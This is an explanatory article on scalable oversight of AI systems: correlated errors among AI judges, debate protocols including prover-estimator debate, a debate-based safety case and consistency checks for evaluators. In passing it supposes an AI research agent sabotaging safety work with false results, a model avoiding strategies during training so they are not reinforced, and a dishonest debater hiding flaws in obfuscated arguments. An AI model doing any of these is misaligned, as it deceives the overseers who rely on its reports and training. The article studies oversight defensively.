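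Repeated votes added little because they were correlated. Calculations that assumed independent votes missed the panels' actual accuracy by about 8 percentage points in the median case, while calculations that included the correlation missed it by less than 1. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Its results are weaker evidence, because it was right less than half the time and voting wouldn't have helped even if the votes had been independent.

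Those calculations treat some questions as harder for a model than others. For the nine-leaf tree with a correlation of 0.7, they imply that a majority vote of three would reduce the error rate at each leaf only from 5% to 4.8%. The sound report would then pass 64% of the time, compared with 94% if the votes were independent.

Different models share fewer errors, but they still share many. For the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with roughly 94% if their errors had been independent.

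*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found similar correlations among 21 combinations of models and prompts. The average was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Researchers often convert such figures into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With 21 evaluators and an average correlation of 0.36, this gives 2.6. Adding evaluators can never raise the number above 1 divided by the correlation. Panels can still be useful. The one in SynthAVE, unlike the panel of nine, did better than any of its members.

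Correlation has a different effect on contradictions. Suppose again that two evaluations judge the nine leaves of a sound report, each with a reliability of 95%:

| Correlation between the two evaluations' errors | Verdicts contradict | Both verdicts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 36% |
| 1 | 0% | 37% |

Each evaluation is wrong 37% of the time in every row. As the correlation rises, the two evaluations contradict each other less often and make the same mistake more often, and comparing their verdicts can't reveal a shared mistake. The row for 0.4 shows roughly what one might expect from two different models, and the rows for 0.7 and 0.95 show roughly what one might expect from one model used twice. The real figures could differ, because researchers measured these correlations on questions harder than the leaves in this example.

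Evaluators can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same bad source. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's analysis, nine evaluators each usually err 20% of the time, but in one case in ten they share misleading evidence and each err 80% of the time. This raises the majority's error rate from 2.0% to 11.6%. Adding evaluators would hardly help. Aksu proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right, which here is 10%. If shared influences never make members more likely to be wrong than right, a growing panel still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

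Unanimous votes are then less reliable than they look. If the misleading evidence makes each evaluator err 90% of the time instead of 80%, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with 12% of all verdicts. This happens because nine evaluators with a 20% chance of error each seldom all agree, whereas nine who have all been misled often do. An overseer who has a person check only the close votes would miss many of these errors. In this example, checking the same number of verdicts at random works slightly better, and choosing them by how much a check is expected to help works better still, partly because it includes the unanimous ones.

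Using evaluators that work in different ways may help more than adding votes. *Theoria* (2026) compared three methods of checking informal reasoning. At least one method failed on 15 problems, but all three failed on only two of them. The sample is small, and a system would still need a way to choose between methods when they disagree.

### Combining uncertain answers that depend on each other

The calculations so far treat each judgement as right or wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that existing methods of recursive oversight depend too heavily on this assumption. Writing for the UK AI Security Institute, they consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Someone then has to combine many studies into an estimate of how likely the new system is to be pursuing a hidden goal.

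Bowkis and colleagues first object that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all assume that a person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Experts will still disagree on some leaves, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting the task is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

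Bowkis and colleagues also object to how these methods put the answers back together. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. A safety assessment instead has to combine probabilities, and the studies behind them may all be wrong for the same reason. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that an AI system is safe. The risk looks very low if the papers are independent, but it is much higher if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory is false.

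In the drug example, suppose ten trials each find the drug safe, and evaluators correctly estimate that each trial has a 20% chance of being misleading. The drug is dangerous only if all ten are misleading. If the trials are independent, the probability of that is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten used the same liver test, and there is a 10% chance that the test doesn't detect the damage this drug causes. Each trial can still have a 20% chance of being misleading overall, with the rest of the risk coming from its own flaws. The probability that all ten are misleading is now at least 10%, about a million times higher.

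Each evaluator gave the right probability for one trial, and the probabilities are the same in both cases. Only someone who compares the trials can discover that they share a test, and a tree that assigns each trial to a separate evaluator doesn't assign anyone to compare them.

No simple correction works for every tree. Errors that occur together make the root more reliable when every leaf must be right, up to 95% in the nine-leaf example, but far less reliable when the conclusion needs only one sound trial out of ten. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of studies can be related even when no two of them are, so comparing them in pairs may not reveal the problem.

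They mention Bayesian networks, which safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, as a possible remedy. But a network can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of. Another option is to base the assessment on a few important studies, which leaves fewer dependencies to work out. But if an AI agent selects the studies, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

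The experiments support only part of this theoretical argument. The measurements by Yang and colleagues confirm that AI evaluators share errors when they judge the same question, but they don't show how strongly errors correlate across different questions in one tree. The argument about combining studies depends on that correlation.

*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, evaluates reviewers' comments in several steps. The last step went wrong 31% of the time when the earlier steps were right and 47% of the time when they weren't. Errors passing from one step to the next probably don't explain all of this increase, because the errors were concentrated in a few difficult papers. A paper that is hard to understand can cause a mistake at every step, even if no step relies on the one before it.

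## Prover-estimator debate and the stability of an argument

A single wrong leaf in the argument tree is especially hard to catch in debate, because the judge follows only one path and will probably miss it. A dishonest debater can exploit this without ambiguous wording, even against an equally capable opponent.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose the debaters are arguing about whether a 600-digit number is prime. It is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides that interval into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

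Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to find the factor, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time, so he has to guess. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice wins, because her claim about it is true. If he picks the right range, she splits it into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again. The chance that he guesses right five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. Cross-examining copies of Alice wouldn't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

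Beth Barnes introduced this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. The judge can't solve it by rejecting every long argument that an opponent calls flawed, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument. Checking a single step doesn't help either, because the step will almost certainly be correct even in a dishonest argument.

In the primes example, a judge might still tell the two apart, since mathematicians understand why the fast test works. Judges had no such clue in the physics debates at OpenAI, where it seemed possible to construct obfuscated arguments for every question the researchers were studying, including the iceberg puzzle. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, because it can split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

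### Paying for inconsistency between levels

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a version of debate in which Bob can say how unsure he is instead of having to guess. Alice, the prover, answers the root question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the root claim is true. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
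2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim.

At a leaf, a human judge decides whether the claim is true.

Alice's payment depends on two probabilities for the same claim: the one Bob gave earlier, and the one that his probabilities for its subclaims imply:

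payment = weight × direction × (implied probability − earlier probability)

The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". At a leaf, the judge's answer (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the implied probability. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Before the leaf, Alice therefore earns money only when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent between levels and she has predicted the direction of the change. The exception is a small payment at the start, which she is more likely to get if Bob's first probability favours her answer.

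Suppose that a drug is safe, that three trials each support this, and that any two of them are enough to establish it. Bob gives the root claim, that the drug is safe, a probability of 30%, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob then gives each trial an independent 80% chance of supporting the claim, the implied probability is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90%, and Alice earns 0.6 times the weight for that round. Bob can avoid this by giving each trial about 36%, which is consistent with 30% for the root. But then Alice picks one trial and says "too low" again. When the judge confirms that the trial supports the claim, she earns 0.64 times a larger weight.

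An honest Bob can also defend himself against the argument about primes. He gives a probability of 0 that the number is prime and 90% that any one range contains no factor. He adds that if nine of the ranges contain none, the tenth must contain one. His numbers are therefore consistent, since they imply that the ten claims can't all be true.

If the judge could check a range directly, Alice might pick one and say that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten she would gain 0.1, and otherwise lose 0.9, so her average gain would be 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Splitting the range further doesn't help her, because Bob can spread his remaining 10% over the smaller ranges.

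These rewards make Bob's numbers consistent with the judge's answers, which may be wrong. A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people always found claims with negative sentiment improbable. Irving replied that a bias like this could make the result unsafe even if people evaluated every branch of the tree. He added that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

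### How much small errors can matter

An honest Alice can expose Bob only if a lie about a claim forces him to lie noticeably about at least one of its subclaims. If tiny errors in the subclaims can reverse the answer above them, Bob can be completely wrong about the root and almost right about everything below it. The theory therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and these errors may be linked in any way. The argument has a factor of ρ if ρ is the smallest number that guarantees

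P(wrong answer to the claim above) ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε. In other words, errors of one percentage point in the subclaims can change the probability of the claim above by at most ρ percentage points.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with a claim that counts as true if most published studies support it. Suppose two thirds of the studies favour a drug. To change the majority, at least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are all wrong together with probability 4ε, each one is wrong with probability ε. The claim is then wrong with probability 4ε, so the factor is 4.

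The same reasoning works for any rule that requires at least *m* true subclaims. If *k* subclaims are true, and *k* is at least *m*, then

ρ = k / (k − m + 1)

The denominator is the number of errors needed to change the outcome. For 99 studies, this gives:

| Rule | Favourable studies | Errors needed to change the outcome | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
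| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All must be favourable | 99 | 1 | 99 |

An argument that needs all *q* of its subclaims to be true has a factor of *q*. Suppose that exactly one subclaim is wrong with probability *q*ε, and otherwise none are, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability ε, but the claim that depends on them is wrong with probability *q*ε. This is the worst case, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. With 50 critical leaves and errors of 1%, the root can be off by 50 percentage points, compared with about 40 under the reliability formula, which assumes independent errors.

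Factors multiply from level to level, so the nine-leaf tree, with three subclaims at each split, has a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. But these trees are fragile only when they lead to approval. If one of the 50 critical leaves fails, the root is wrong only if that leaf is wrong, so the factor is 1. Alice can therefore give a very stable argument for rejecting a drug by pointing to one failed requirement, but she can't give one for approving it.

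### Linked errors and the 2026 correction

The definition above comes from a July 2026 revision of the protocol's proof, which corrected an error in the main theorem. The revision limits only Bob's overall error on each subclaim (a marginal probability limit), whereas the original version limited his error on each subclaim given any answers to the earlier ones (a conditional probability limit).

Suppose again that three trials support a drug, two are enough, and Bob can be off by at most 1% on each. Under the original definition, the second trial has at most a 1% chance of being wrong even if the first is wrong, so the chance that two or more are wrong is only about 0.03%.

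Under the revised definition, Bob can give each of the three pairs of trials a 0.5% chance of being wrong together. Each trial belongs to two pairs, so it is still wrong 1% of the time. But the claim above is now wrong 1.5% of the time, 50 times as often as before. Bob's conditional probabilities are far off, since he gives the second trial a 50% chance of being wrong if the first is. Alice can rarely exploit this, because the protocol draws the earlier answers at random from Bob's probabilities, and the first trial comes out wrong in only 1% of debates.

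The revision also changes which arguments qualify. The original theorem required a factor below 1, so errors had to shrink on the way up. Barnes pointed out in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that this excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. With marginal probabilities, the factor is never below 1, because Bob can always say that all the errors happen together. The revised theorem allows larger factors with a larger penalty, so an argument that needs two steps to be right, with a factor of 2, can qualify.

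Brown-Cohen and Irving had also reported, using the original definition, that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each human judgement. Under the revised definition, extra evidence doesn't necessarily help. For example, an argument that needs ten subclaims has a factor of 10. If each subclaim rests on three pieces of evidence, and two are enough, the factor for the whole argument rises to 10 × 1.5 = 15.

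Majorities are less likely to be wrong when the errors are independent, but someone has to establish that they are. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could do this. For example, the ten drug trials that shared a liver test might have looked independent.

### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

The theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest Alice can earn a reward whatever Bob does. If her argument has *d* levels with a factor of at most ρ at each one, and she knows the answers to her own subclaims, she earns on average at least

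1 / ρ^(d+1)

where the weight of a payment at a leaf is 1.

Soundness means that she can't earn as much by lying. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can reduce by doing more computation. If η is 1% of the honest reward, Alice must answer about 99% of questions correctly to earn as much as an honest debater. This is an average, so it doesn't rule out that her few wrong answers are the most important ones.

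The honest reward is small because a lie can shrink by a factor of ρ at each level before the judge sees it. Later payoffs need larger weights to cancel out Bob's earlier gains. With a factor of 4 and five levels, the honest reward is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, of the largest payoff at a leaf. Training has to detect differences of this size among payoffs that vary much more from one debate to the next.

Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, *q*, because his strategy assigns a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of answers. The limit on his computation contains a factor of at least 2^(2q), which is about a million for 10 subclaims and a trillion for 20. A claim about 99 studies is therefore impractical to split all at once. Alice has to split her argument into a few subclaims at a time, which adds levels and makes the reward smaller.

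The proof also only shows that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, which Bob doesn't have, so training would have to find the strategy in some other way. The right strategy for Bob also depends on Alice's, so he has to keep adapting as hers changes.

### A simpler protocol with the same limit

Li and colleagues avoid some of these problems by having Alice answer her own subclaims. Bob calculates the factor of her argument, and she loses immediately if it exceeds a set limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

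If Alice says that two thirds of the studies favour the drug, Bob picks one of the studies she listed as favourable at random. If most studies don't favour the drug, at least a quarter of those she listed don't either, so he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim. More generally, he catches a false answer at the root with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With a factor of 4 and five levels, the chance of catching a false answer is 1 in 1,024 per debate, so about 4,700 debates would catch one with 99% probability. Each debate needs only one human judgement, whereas a tree with 99 subclaims under every claim has about 9.5 billion leaves after five levels. The guarantee applies to every question, not only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other one does.

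Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not inspect. If every split has a factor of at least ρ and every leaf is a different question, the number of judgements must grow in proportion to ρ^d. In the example, a checker who is right 99% of the time needs at least about 1,000 judgements.

If an argument needs all 99 of its leaves to be true, and one might be false but nobody knows which, someone has to check nearly all of them. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a similar impossibility result for proofs with a single prover. Checking fewer leaves would require knowing more about the judgements, such as how the answer to one question limits the answer to another.

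### Correct arguments that the rules exclude

An honest Alice may have only a fragile argument, even if it is correct. She then loses under Li and colleagues' rules, and in prover-estimator debate a dishonest Bob can deny her the reward. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) accept this outcome because the system then gives no answer instead of a false one. But they note that the protocol would be of little use if this happened for a large share of relevant questions.

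One reason to accept the loss is that fragile arguments are unreliable when people judge the steps. Li and colleagues say one should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on vague human judgements and could fail because of any one of them. *How to Avoid Debate* likewise argues that a result isn't very meaningful if a few human errors would change it. The nine-leaf tree, in which two independent teams often contradicted each other on a sound report, supports this view.

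But many good arguments are fragile. A mathematical proof depends on every step, and one faulty line can break a computer program. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples for which she first described the problem.

Jacob Pfau, one of Buhl's co-authors, asked Barnes why, since obfuscated arguments should now only prevent some honest arguments from winning. She replied that this had always been the problem. A system can easily avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it then loses the honest arguments that look the same.

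Barnes sees two possible ways forward. Stable arguments may exist for most of what AI models know, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by giving more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a new protocol might detect when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. In the primes example, they could quickly spot a false step in the proof behind the fast test, but they couldn't find the range that contains the factor.

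How much this loss matters depends on how accurately and quickly the leaves can be checked. If a program can check every leaf almost perfectly, debate is unnecessary. If people judge 50 critical leaves and are wrong about 5% of them, they will probably reject a correct argument anyway. The loss matters most for long arguments whose leaves people can judge very accurately but don't have time to check in full.

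### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute. Their sketch shows how a company might use debate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent that does safety research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company would have to defend four claims:

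1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters who play this well are honest on all but a small share of questions.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to support claim 2. Its soundness doesn't depend on stability, so the July 2026 correction mainly affects how many questions the system can answer, not how often it gives false answers.

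Buhl and colleagues support claim 4 by placing the agent in an offline data centre, where it works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A guarantee about average errors suits this setting because a few wrong answers can do only limited harm. It wouldn't be enough where one mistake could be catastrophic.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could currently make a strong safety case this way. A model might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and there is no reliable way to rule this out. The case also assumes that human judgements at the leaves are accurate enough. Bowkis and colleagues' objections suggest that this assumption is hard to meet in safety research.

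### The first training experiment

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to train models on prover-estimator debate. They used reading-comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words. Each root claim was that a particular answer was correct. Copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, played the prover and the estimator, and larger models from OpenAI and Google judged the leaves in place of people.

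Neither debater learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% over up to 100 rounds of training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although training the larger one took four days. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

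Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, rather than model size. Their experiment can't establish this, because even the largest model was small by 2026 standards and, as they acknowledge, the training runs were limited and the trees shallow. The debates also contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments.

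The training also departed from the protocol. Guan and Hou scored the estimator's probabilities against the larger models' answers to the subclaims, and based the prover's reward on the same models' feedback. In the original protocol, most rewards depend on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent between levels, and the judge sees only the last claim. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models can learn from rewards for inconsistency. It also used answers to intermediate subclaims, which an overseer usually wouldn't have.

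Barnes and Irving both want more experiments with human participants. Barnes favours well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and would measure success by whether they reach the right answer very reliably, rather than just slightly more often than without debate. Pfau suggests testing how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau isn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

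## Checks that reveal inconsistent judgements

In prover-estimator debate, Alice earns money by exposing inconsistent probabilities. An overseer can look for such inconsistencies in any tree by asking related questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known relation. If the evaluators' answers violate that relation, the overseer can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct ones. Software engineers have long tested programs this way and call it metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests of language models.

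Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed the approach for AI models whose decisions people can't judge, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They began with chess engines, which play far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. On 200,000 such positions, the engine Leela Chess Zero usually gave the original and the changed board similar evaluations. But in 6.1% of cases the two evaluations differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and in 0.09% by more than 0.5. Even a beginner can see that when the two differ, at least one is wrong, though not which one.

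Seven checks of this kind suit a tree of judgements:

| Check | Inconsistency it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a leaf with the same evaluator | Over time | Errors the evaluator repeats |
| Send the leaf to another evaluator | Between evaluators | Errors the evaluators share |
| Place the same passage in two branches | Between paths | Errors that occur in both branches |
| Reword the question | Between wordings | Errors that don't depend on wording |
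| Ask the negation | Between a claim and its opposite | Conflicts among three or more claims |
| Look for cycles | Joint inconsistency among preferences | A steady preference for the wrong quality |
| Recut the task | Contradictory verdicts | Errors that occur with every cut |

### Repeating a judgement

Suppose 10% of an evaluator's judgements would flip on a second asking. If an overseer repeats 30 leaves once each, the chance of seeing at least one flip is

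1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

If each question has one right answer, a flip means that one of the two judgements is wrong, so a 10% flip rate means at least 5% of the judgements are wrong. Seeing no flips proves less, because even with a 1% flip rate, 30 repeats will show none 74% of the time. At that rate, the overseer needs 299 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing a flip.

Repeating a judgement can't reveal a mistake that the evaluator makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the two models rated 300 answers written by a small language model and nearly always repeated their scores exactly. Nine people rated the same answers and agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97. The models' scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the people's average, and were too high by 23 and 10 points out of 100. Comparing the two models would have revealed that one was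 more lenient, but not that both were too lenient.

An overseer can find inconsistency between paths by placing the same passage in two branches and asking the same question about it. In the drug example, a factual question such as why patients left the trial works better than asking whether the dropouts are a problem, because the right answer to the second question can differ between the two paths.

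Some differences between the branches will be random. Suppose judgements flip 10% of the time within a branch and 20% of the time between branches. With 30 pairs of each kind, the overseer should expect about three flips within branches and six between them, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 300 pairs of each kind, the expected numbers are 30 and 60, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The overseer therefore needs far more repeats to find the cause of the flips than to find a single flip.

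### Rewording the question

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated the effect of wording from random variation in this way. They gave 25 AI evaluators 880 items, with two wordings of the question for each item, and asked each wording twice. One pair of questions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They then compared two rates of agreement:

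loss from rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

Rewording the question reduced models' agreement with their earlier judgements by an average of 18 percentage points when they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, 6 points when they judged facts, and 3 to 5 points when they compared two texts. These averages exclude cases in which a model repeated fewer than 90% of its judgements when the wording stayed the same, because it had less agreement to lose. Meta's Llama 3 8B always repeated its coherence rating when the wording stayed the same, but gave a different rating to a third of the summaries when the wording changed. An overseer who only repeated questions would have missed this inconsistency.

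A faulty check can also make models look less consistent than they are. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, one wording reversed the meaning of the answers, which lowered every model's measured consistency. The researchers withdrew that version.

The overseer's choice of which passage to reword also matters. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction. But when they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions and 7% of its "violation" predictions changed.

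### Asking the opposite question

Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of 0.70 that a drug is safe and, when asked separately, 0.45 that it isn't. The two probabilities add up to 1.15 instead of 1. Whatever the correct probability is, the two errors add up to at least 0.15, so at least one answer is off by 0.075 or more.

One way to measure such a violation is by how much money the evaluator could lose. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. An evaluator who buys both bets pays 1.15 and gets back 1, because exactly one of the claims is true. The loss is 0.15, or 0.075 per bet. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every sure loss of this kind if and only if a single probability distribution fits all of them.

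Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a similar measure based on arbitrage, which means making a certain profit from prices that don't fit together. In their imaginary market, a trader can change the price of an outcome and, if that outcome happens, earns the natural logarithm of the new price divided by the old one. The size of a violation is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If the evaluator gives probability *a* to a claim and *b* to its negation, that is

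violation = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For 0.70 and 0.45, this gives

−2 ln(√(0.70 × 0.55) + √(0.30 × 0.45)) = −2 ln 0.988 = 0.024

The trader does this by changing the prices to 0.63 and 0.37, and earns 0.024 whether or not the drug is safe. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 produce a violation of about 0.01.

The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. The sum of the probabilities 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.10 away from 1, but their violation is 0.057. This strictness seems right for a rare danger, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

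OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of these checks on questions from prediction markets. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The test used 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which applied. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average and Qwen's by 0.293. Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. These figures for Qwen come from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the start of its answer. When it wrote out its probabilities as numbers, the average error was 0.122.

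Negation checks can also miss conflicts among three claims. Jev gave the three labels an average probability of 0.38 each, for a total of 1.14. An evaluator who gave each label 0.38 and each negation 0.62 would pass every negation check, and the overseer would find the problem only by adding up the probabilities of all three labels.

### Looking for cycles

A single evaluator, like a majority vote, can produce a cycle by preferring report A to B, B to C, and C to A. But an evaluator can avoid cycles without judging well. One who flips a coin for each of the three comparisons produces a cycle in only two of the eight possible patterns, or 25% of the time, and one who always prefers the longer report never does.

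*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries formed a cycle. But each document has 56 such groups, and 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. For some other qualities, up to 67% of documents did.

Some documents caused far more cycles than others. Mistral Small had the highest rate of cycles, 4.1%. If its cycles had been independent, about 90% of the documents would have had at least one, but only half did. In the worst document, 30% of the groups formed a cycle, which is more than coin flips would produce on average. The check can therefore help an overseer find material that an evaluator has trouble judging.

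When evaluators can declare a tie, some apparent violations are harmless. Suppose three reports deserve scores of 70, 74 and 78, and an evaluator notices only differences of more than 5 points. The evaluator will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the third to the first. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that most violations by six small models had this form, and none was a true cycle. *TrustJudge* (2025) also attributes most violations to ties.

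### Recutting the task

An overseer can also divide the same task in two ways and compare the verdicts. This would have exposed the conflict over the passage about liver problems, where the verdict depended on how the task was divided even though every evaluator answered correctly. Such a conflict shows that one of the verdicts is wrong, but not that an evaluator made a mistake. The two verdicts could also agree and both be wrong, for example if the report had left out the liver problems altogether.

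Random errors cause such conflicts too. Two runs of the nine-leaf tree with identical cuts contradict each other 47% of the time on a sound report. The overseer therefore has to run the tree several times with each set of cuts, which uses a lot of resources.

A check that takes less work compares a question with its parts. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a drug works, and a 90% chance that it is safe if it works. The chance that it both works and is safe should then be 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If the evaluator says 50% when asked directly, the answers conflict. The check is weaker if the second question leaves out "if it works", because any answer from 70% to 80% would then fit. On questions from prediction markets, o1-mini failed 41% of the stricter checks and 24% of the weaker ones.

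Li, He and Li made a similar comparison by asking about each of three labels separately and then asking which one applied. Jev's probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average between the two methods.

### Whether consistent evaluators are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues compared the violations of various AI forecasters with their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate:

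| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole against parts, stricter version | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Whole against parts, weaker version | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The check that compares a whole with its parts predicted accuracy best, which is encouraging for recutting. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited set of forecasters, and they acknowledge that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models have more of both.

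Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, rated AI evaluators entirely by their consistency. Thirteen models compared six answers to each of 650 questions, judging each of the 15 pairs in both orders. In the harder version, where a single model had written all six answers, reversing the order changed the verdict on 25% of pairs for the best evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 57% for the worst, Llama 3.1 8B. The figure for human evaluators was 33%, but different people judged the two orders, so it includes disagreement between people.

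Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 judgements on a question would have to change before some ranking fitted them all. If a correct ranking exists, the evaluator must have made at least that many errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.1 on the harder version, so at least 14% of its judgements were wrong. Its verdict changed with the order of the answers on 25% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1, so conflicts between different pairs added little.

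The more consistent models also made fewer errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. Brocai and Becker found a weaker relationship. They had their six models rank school texts and student essays, then compared the results with human rankings. Models that kept their verdicts more often when the order changed tended to rank more accurately, but the correlation was 0.56 across only 12 data points, so it could be due to chance. On the quarter of pairs furthest apart in quality, the correlation was 0.90. Google's Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs of school texts, yet its ranking was about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which kept 78%.

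They explain this with a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability of picking the better text depends on the gap in quality, Δ:

P(better text) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

With a quality gap of 0.1, an evaluator picks the better text 52% of the time, so two independent verdicts differ about half the time. With a gap of 3, the evaluator is right 95% of the time and two verdicts differ 9% of the time. Flips between verdicts are therefore normal on close pairs and mostly cancel out in a ranking, but on distant pairs they are a sign of real mistakes. Flips on close cases matter more in recursive oversight, because a critical leaf may be a close case and a single flip there can reverse the overall verdict.

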